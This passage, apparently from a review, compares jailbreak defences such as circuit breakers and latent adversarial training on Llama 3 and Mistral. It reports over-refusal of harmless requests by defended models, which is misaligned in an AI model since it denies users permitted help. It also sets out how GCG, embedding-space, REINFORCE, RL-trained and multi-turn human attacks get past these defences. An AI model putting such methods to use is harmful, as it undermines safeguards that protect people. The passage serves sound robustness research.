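The gains extended to other languages. Zou and colleagues translated the requests into Mandarin, Italian, Ukrainian, Thai, Zulu and Guarani, and the replies back into English for grading. With RR, Llama 3's ASR was between 2.9% and 5.0% in every language. The original model's ASR ranged from 4.6% in Zulu to 26.6% in Italian, so there was little room for improvement in Zulu. Mistral's results varied more, and its ASR with RR was 12.8% in Thai, compared with 1.7% for R2D2.

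A developer may not need to change the activations, since a probe can monitor them and stop a harmful reply. Zou and colleagues trained two probes on the same text as RR, one linear and one a small neural network. They set the probes' thresholds so that each refused harmless WildChat requests about as often as the RR model did. Over five tests, Llama 3's average ASR was 32.6% originally, 9.0% with the linear probe, 6.8% with the neural probe and 3.1% with RR. On Mistral, the neural probe came closer to RR (14.3% compared with 11.2%) and did better against the embedding-space attack.

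The comparison favoured the probes because the attacker did not know about them. The attacker optimised GCG and the embedding-space attack against the RR model, including its changed activations, but did not try to evade the probes. RR's lead might therefore grow if the attacker targeted the probes too. Zou and colleagues suggest combining RR with a probe, because the probe could also detect when RR has disrupted a reply and replace the nonsense with a clear refusal.

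### The dispute over harmless requests

A model can also lower its ASR by refusing more requests of all kinds, so Zou and colleagues tested for over-refusal on 500 harmless English requests from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Because an RR model may produce nonsense instead of a refusal, they looked for improbable text as well as refusal phrases. Llama 3's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% with RR, and Mistral's from 2.0% to 3.4%. They considered this modest compared with the 20.6% they measured for Claude 3 Opus, a leading commercial model at the time.

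In *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, published days after Gray Swan released the RR models, the research group Confirm Labs reported a much larger increase in refusals. On OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests written to provoke needless refusals, Llama 3's refusal rate rose from 4% to 38.5%.

To explain the gap, Confirm Labs ran five models on both collections. On 200 WildChat requests, Llama 3 refused 5.5%, Llama 3 with RR refused 9% and Claude 3 Opus refused 20%, similar to Zou and colleagues' results. On OR-Bench, Opus refused only 9%, so the RR model was the outlier. Confirm Labs then read the WildChat requests that at least one model had refused and found that most of the refusals had little to do with harm. Claude models often declined to write about copyrighted characters, for example, and some "refusals" were only requests for clarification. Opus's high refusal rate on WildChat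 is therefore weak evidence of whether RR makes a model too cautious about harm.

Confirm Labs suspected that RR had made Llama 3 react to alarming words rather than to the request as a whole. It found that adding a phrase such as "without breaking the law" to a harmless request could make the RR model refuse, even when the request was for help getting Covid treatment. But the model also refused some harmful requests that were phrased as euphemisms or translated into French, so it was doing more than matching words.

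One reader replied that some of these refusals seemed acceptable, because a cautious model might reasonably decline to help install ordinary software when the user adds that no illicit activity will be involved. Confirm Labs answered that developers decide separately which requests to refuse and how hard refusals should be to bypass. Refusing more borderline requests is the easiest way to lower an ASR, so RR's gains look smaller after accounting for the extra refusals. Confirm Labs still considered circuit breakers a major step forward.

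Both points are reasonable, since a product that handles dangerous subjects may need a stricter policy than a general assistant. But a fair comparison of defences should hold the refusal rate constant on both borderline and ordinary requests. Zou and colleagues' probe comparison holds it constant only on WildChat.

Sheshadri and colleagues used a test more like OR-Bench. They had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones, and the Llama 3 model trained with RT-EAT-LAT complied with 99.8% of them. This is encouraging, but they counted refusals by matching phrases, which would miss evasive or useless answers. They did not run OR-Bench itself, so the result cannot be compared directly with RR's 38.5%.

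### Limits of a fixed set of attacks

A fixed set of attacks lets researchers test models under the same conditions, and it can reveal a defence that works mainly against the attack it was trained on, as it did with R2D2. But each ASR comes from one version of an attack, with a particular loss, starting point and search budget, and an attacker who knows the defence can change all of these. Apart from grading errors, the measured rate is therefore closer to a lower bound on how often a determined attacker would succeed than to an estimate of it.

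GCG is an especially limited test of RR, because an RR model may begin compliantly and then lapse into nonsense. GCG's loss can therefore be low even when the reply contains nothing harmful, and it does not favour suffixes that keep the reply coherent. The 2.5% result shows that standard GCG rarely works on this model, but not whether a search with a different loss would do better. The prefilling test has a similar limitation, because Zou and colleagues used generic openings and noted that ones written for the particular request can be more effective.

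Targeted LAT trains against an attacker with nearly the same goal as GCG. Resisting GCG shows that the protection carries over from activations to real prompts, but PAIR is a more independent test because it doesn't use the model's gradients or optimise the probability of a chosen reply.

The two papers' figures cannot be used to rank the methods. Their main GCG results, 2.5% for RR and 0.9% for RT-EAT-LAT, come from different graders. Sheshadri and colleagues also reported results with the HarmBench grader, but the two groups' figures differ under that grader even for the original Llama 3. The figures below are ASRs in per cent from the HarmBench grader, which Zou and colleagues supplemented with manual checks.

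| Test | Original Llama 3 (Zou and colleagues) | With RR | Original Llama 3 (Sheshadri and colleagues) | With RT-EAT-LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 12.4 | 1.2 | 10.4 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 18.7 | 7.5 | 54.0 | 9.3 |
| GCG | 44.5 | 2.5 | 59.6 | 2.1 |
| Prefilled replies | 84.9 | 3.3 | 72.9 | 10.1 |

PAIR succeeded against the original model almost three times as often in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests as in the RR tests, so they probably used a stronger version of the attack, easier requests or more lenient grading. RR has the lower final ASR for PAIR, but RT-EAT-LAT reduced ASR by a larger proportion (83% compared with 60%). RR does better by both measures for prefilled replies. A fair ranking would require running the same attacks on both models with the same grader. Neither group did this, and Sheshadri and colleagues listed the comparison as future work.

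## Results under stronger attacks and human testing

Outside researchers began retesting the defended models within weeks of their release, and most of them tested RR. Attack success rates against RR range from under 6% to 100%, depending on what the attacker could change, what the attack optimised for and how much effort went into it.

### Repairing the embedding-space test

In July 2024 Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler reran Zou and colleagues' embedding-space attack on RR with an improved search, keeping the original code base, evaluation script and HarmBench grader. The attack's ASR rose from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama 3 with RR, and from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral with RR. The attack is a numerical search, so even though it is powerful, a low success rate can result from poor tuning rather than from the model's robustness.

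They then graded several replies per request and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful, which gave an ASR of 100% on both models. This standard is looser than the one Zou and colleagues used, and it creates more chances for grading errors, so Schwinn and Geisler checked a random sample of 20 replies by hand. They found one that the grader had wrongly marked as harmful, although other replies to the same request did succeed. Of 20 replies marked harmless, three were harmful, so the grader's errors probably didn't inflate the result. The looser standard is also realistic for this threat, since someone running a model on their own hardware can generate as many replies as they like and keep the best.

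Schwinn and Geisler pointed out that embedding-space attacks also succeed against undefended models, and that the threat applies mainly to models with public weights. An attacker who can run this attack on Llama 3 with RR could download the original Llama 3 instead. The result therefore matters more as a correction to Zou and colleagues' figures than as a practical danger. They had used this attack as a proxy for the worst case, and their figures were far too low for that purpose.

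### Changing what GCG optimises

The standard GCG result needed a different kind of check, because GCG optimises only a fixed opening, after which an RR model can still lapse into nonsense. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, replaced this objective with one based on the model's own replies. For a request x and suffix s, their attack tries to maximise

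Σ p(r | x, s) · H(r), summed over all possible replies r

where p(r | x, s) is the probability of a reply and H(r) is a grader's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how harmful it is. If the grader is well calibrated, the sum is the probability of getting a harmful reply, which is what the attacker actually wants. Nobody can compute it over every reply, so the attack estimates it from a few replies at each step. It favours suffixes that make the more harmful ones likelier and the less harmful ones less likely.

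Suppose one suffix gives the fixed opening a probability of 60%, but only one in 20 of the replies that start this way is harmful. If no other replies are harmful, the overall chance of success is 3%. Another suffix gives the same opening a probability of only 10%, but 30% of all replies are harmful, many of them with different openings. GCG ranks the first suffix higher, while the new objective ranks the second higher. Geisler and colleagues show a real example of the first case, in which GCG gave the opening a probability of over 60% on one of Google's Gemma models and the model still finished its reply harmlessly.

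They tested the new objective on 200 HarmBench requests and left GCG's other settings unchanged. The ASR rose from 35% to 73% on the original Llama 3 and from 2% to 23% on Llama 3 with RR. RR therefore reduced attack success by 94% under the old objective and by 68% under the new one, so its protection was much weaker but still substantial.

The paper's abstract gives a larger increase for RR, from 2% to 50%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 2% covers all 200 requests. The 50% comes from a variant that starts from harmful replies obtained from the undefended Llama 3, and it covers only the requests for which the attack on that model succeeded. If those are the 73% of requests in the main experiment, half of them would be about 37% of the full set. The variant does show that an attacker with the undefended version of a model can use it to attack the defended version more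 effectively.

Further experiments on the original Llama 3 help explain why the objective mattered. Using the new objective only to select among GCG's candidate suffixes gave most of the benefit, and even random changes selected this way did better than standard GCG. Standard GCG had apparently been generating useful suffixes but discarding them because it used the wrong objective.

Two features of the experiment could make the 23% too high. The grader that guided the search also scored the final replies, so the search may have exploited the grader's errors. In a human study, *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) found that automated graders can overestimate ASR by up to 213%, or roughly triple it. Geisler and colleagues also noticed that RR models often began to stutter late in a reply, so some replies counted as successes may be less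 useful to an attacker than a complete answer. The 23% could also be too low, because they had a limited computing budget and did not tune the attack for RR.

Other token attacks also did better than standard GCG. In *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, Confirm Labs reported that RR was moderately vulnerable when the search targeted a different response opening, and highly vulnerable when the model's activations guided the search. In *LatentBreak*, Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025) used activations to guide small wording changes. Their success rates were 5.7% on Llama 3 with RR, compared with 0.0% for GCG, and 23.9% on Mistral with RR, compared with 0.6% for GCG.

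### An attacker that learns

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest success rate against circuit breakers for an attack using ordinary text, an ASR of 100% on HarmBench. The attacker was a language model trained with reinforcement learning. It proposed a prompt, received the defended model's reply and a score, and tried again, and training reinforced whatever had worked. It was also given the section of Zou and colleagues' paper that explains how circuit breakers work. TheQuoted study attacked 12 defences in total, most of which had originally reported ASRs near zero, and got above 90% on most of them.

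Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they were not exploiting the scoring, which makes the result more convincing than one from an automated grader alone. But they devote only a sentence or two to circuit breakers and do not break the result down by type of request or effort needed. Few outsiders could obtain the attacking model, which was proprietary and had no safety training.

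Nasr and colleagues' explanation does not quite fit RR. They group circuit breakers with defences that train on a fixed set of attacks, and argue that such training fails against new ones. RR's training text contains harmful replies rather than attack prompts, so overfitting to known attacks cannot be the main reason it failed. More likely, its training covered only a sample of the activations that can accompany harmful text, and a persistent search found others. Nasr and colleagues consider adversarial training with an attacker inside the training loop more promising, at least against the kind of attack used in training. Targeted LAT trains this way, but it was not among the 12 defences.

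### People in conversation

These attacks all use a single prompt, but real users can hold a conversation. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced testers at Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, attack four defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The defences were RR, LAT, Cygnet and DeRTa, which trains a model to refuse even partway through a harmful reply.

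The testers worked on 240 HarmBench requests through a chat interface. They could not see the model's weights or probabilities, or write the beginning of its replies. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three people could try the same request independently. An attempt counted as a success only if the tester, a second person and finally GPT-4o, using HarmBench's grading instructions, all accepted it. Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks, with HarmBench's default settings, on the three defences whose weights were public. People then reviewed every reply that GPT-4o marked as harmful. The combined figure below counts a request as broken if any of the six attacks succeeded.

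| Measure | RR | LAT | Cygnet | DeRTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, several turns (ASR) | 51.7% | 75.4% | 70.4% | 87.9% |
| Six automated attacks combined (ASR) | 8.3% | 10.0% | Not run | 68.3% |
| PAIR (ASR) | 5.4% | 5.8% | Not run | 29.6% |
| GCG (ASR) | 2.9% | 2.9% | Not run | 35.0% |
| Mean time per successful human attack | 13.9 min | 17.3 min | 16.5 min | 12.6 min |

This experiment compares RR and LAT directly, using the same base model, requests and grader, which the original papers did not do. The two defences held up almost equally well against automated attacks. GCG succeeded on seven of the 240 requests against each model, and all six attacks together succeeded on 20 against RR and 24 against LAT. Human testers succeeded on about 124 against RR and 181 against LAT.

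That gap is too large to be chance variation among requests, but differences among the testers may account for some of it. Li and colleagues used a changing group of testers, with at least six per defence, and acknowledge that their skill and experience varied. The difference in training methods may also contribute. RR acts on harmful text wherever it occurs, while targeted LAT trains the model to refuse an explicit harmful request. In a long conversation the harmful purpose may never appear in one clear request, and about 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench took more than one turn.

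Cygnet's result shows how poorly automated tests can predict performance against people. Cygnet had done better than RR in Zou and colleagues' tests, but people succeeded against it more often. The 70.4% counts only successes before Cygnet's harmful-content detector was triggered. The detector ends the conversation on the chat site, but the testers could continue through the programming interface, which raised the total to 77.5%. Li and colleagues warn against subtracting one paper's figure from the other's because the two papers may have used different system prompts.

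The mean times are harder to interpret. RR had the lowest human ASR but a shorter mean time than LAT or Cygnet. The average includes only successful attacks, so a defence that completely blocks the hardest requests removes them from its own average. The times also don't show how much work the defences added for attackers, because the testers did not attack the original Llama 3 under the same conditions.

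The testers' comments give some idea of the missing comparison. One thought LAT only marginally harder to break than ordinary Llama 3, while another found it harder than most models they had worked with. Several described RR as extremely sensitive to particular terms. It could start producing nonsense even during innocent questions about medicine, and the conversation usually couldn't be recovered afterwards. LAT more often cut its reply short, and after refusing something harmful it sometimes refused harmless questions too. These impressions come from an optional survey, but they fit the concerns about over-refusal in benchmark tests of RR. They also suggest that LAT's near-perfect compliance with isolated harmless requests may not carry over to conversations that have already touched on a dangerous subject.

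Li and colleagues caution against using their table to compare human and automated attacks directly. People had several turns and a time limit, whereas the automated attacks had one turn and a compute limit. Human testing also cost orders of magnitude more, so an experiment with equal budgets might give different results. In other respects the human figures are probably conservative, because GPT-4o rejected around 11% to 12% of the RR and LAT jailbreaks that human reviewers had accepted, and a real attacker could spend far longer than 30 minutes on the one request that mattered to them.

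### The thinner record on LAT

LAT has had much less scrutiny than RR. Published results for the repaired embedding-space attack, REINFORCE-GCG, LatentBreak and Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker cover RR but not LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues' main jailbreak tests did not include an embedding-space attack either, so there was no original figure to correct.

*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025), which proposes a competing defence, provides the main additional evidence. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, it reports ASRs against a LAT model of 1.0% for GCG, 30.0% for PAIR and 75.0% for what it calls an adaptive attack. These results resemble Li and colleagues' findings, with strong resistance to GCG and much weaker resistance to other methods. But the paper uses LAT as a baseline for its own method, and its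 LAT model may differ from the ones that Sheshadri and colleagues tested.

LAT did worse than RR in the one experiment where people attacked both defences, so having been broken by fewer published attacks does not show that LAT is more robust. There is also no good reason to assume that every attack on RR would work equally well on LAT, since RR models tend to produce nonsense and LAT models tend to refuse.

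### Worst case or added cost

How much these attacks count against the defences depends on what one expects a defence to do. Nasr and colleagues take the standard view in computer security, which assumes that the attacker knows how the system works and has plenty of computing power. They set aside how hard each defence is to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours is not secure in the way that cryptography is, where an attack would need more computation than anyone has. RR fails by this standard, because a single reliable attack is enough to show that a defence is not robust.

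When Confirm Labs published its tests, one reader objected that it had chosen a new opening using a single harmful request and then evaluated it on that same request. This reader was interested in how much extra work a defence creates for the attacker, and said that if GCG needed four times as many runs per success, and openings chosen by hand for each request, that would be a very strong result for circuit breakers. The reader also warned that apparent jailbreaks often fail on requests that need detailed technical knowledge. Confirm Labs replied that the weakness had been very easy to find, since the fourth opening it tried had worked. Another reader argued that even one case is informative for a defence against deliberate attackers.

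*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* objects that the newer attacks by Nasr and colleagues require "unrealistic amounts of compute" and argues that a standard test should also be efficient. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that filters they bypassed can still be useful against unsophisticated attackers.

The worst-case standard is right when a single correct answer could do serious damage, or when an attacker can share a working jailbreak so that others don't have to repeat the search. It is too strict for everyday misuse, where many people will give up after a few refusals and a defence can reduce harm without stopping everyone. But to claim that benefit, a developer needs to know how much more effort an attack takes with the defence in place, and few of these experiments measured that. REINFORCE-GCG comes closest, because it ran the same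 attack for the same number of steps on Llama 3 with and without RR, and RR still prevented most of the successes. There is no equivalent comparison for human attackers. A mean of 14 or 17 minutes per success is a small obstacle for a determined person, and without a figure for the original Llama 3, it is unclear how much of that time the defence added.
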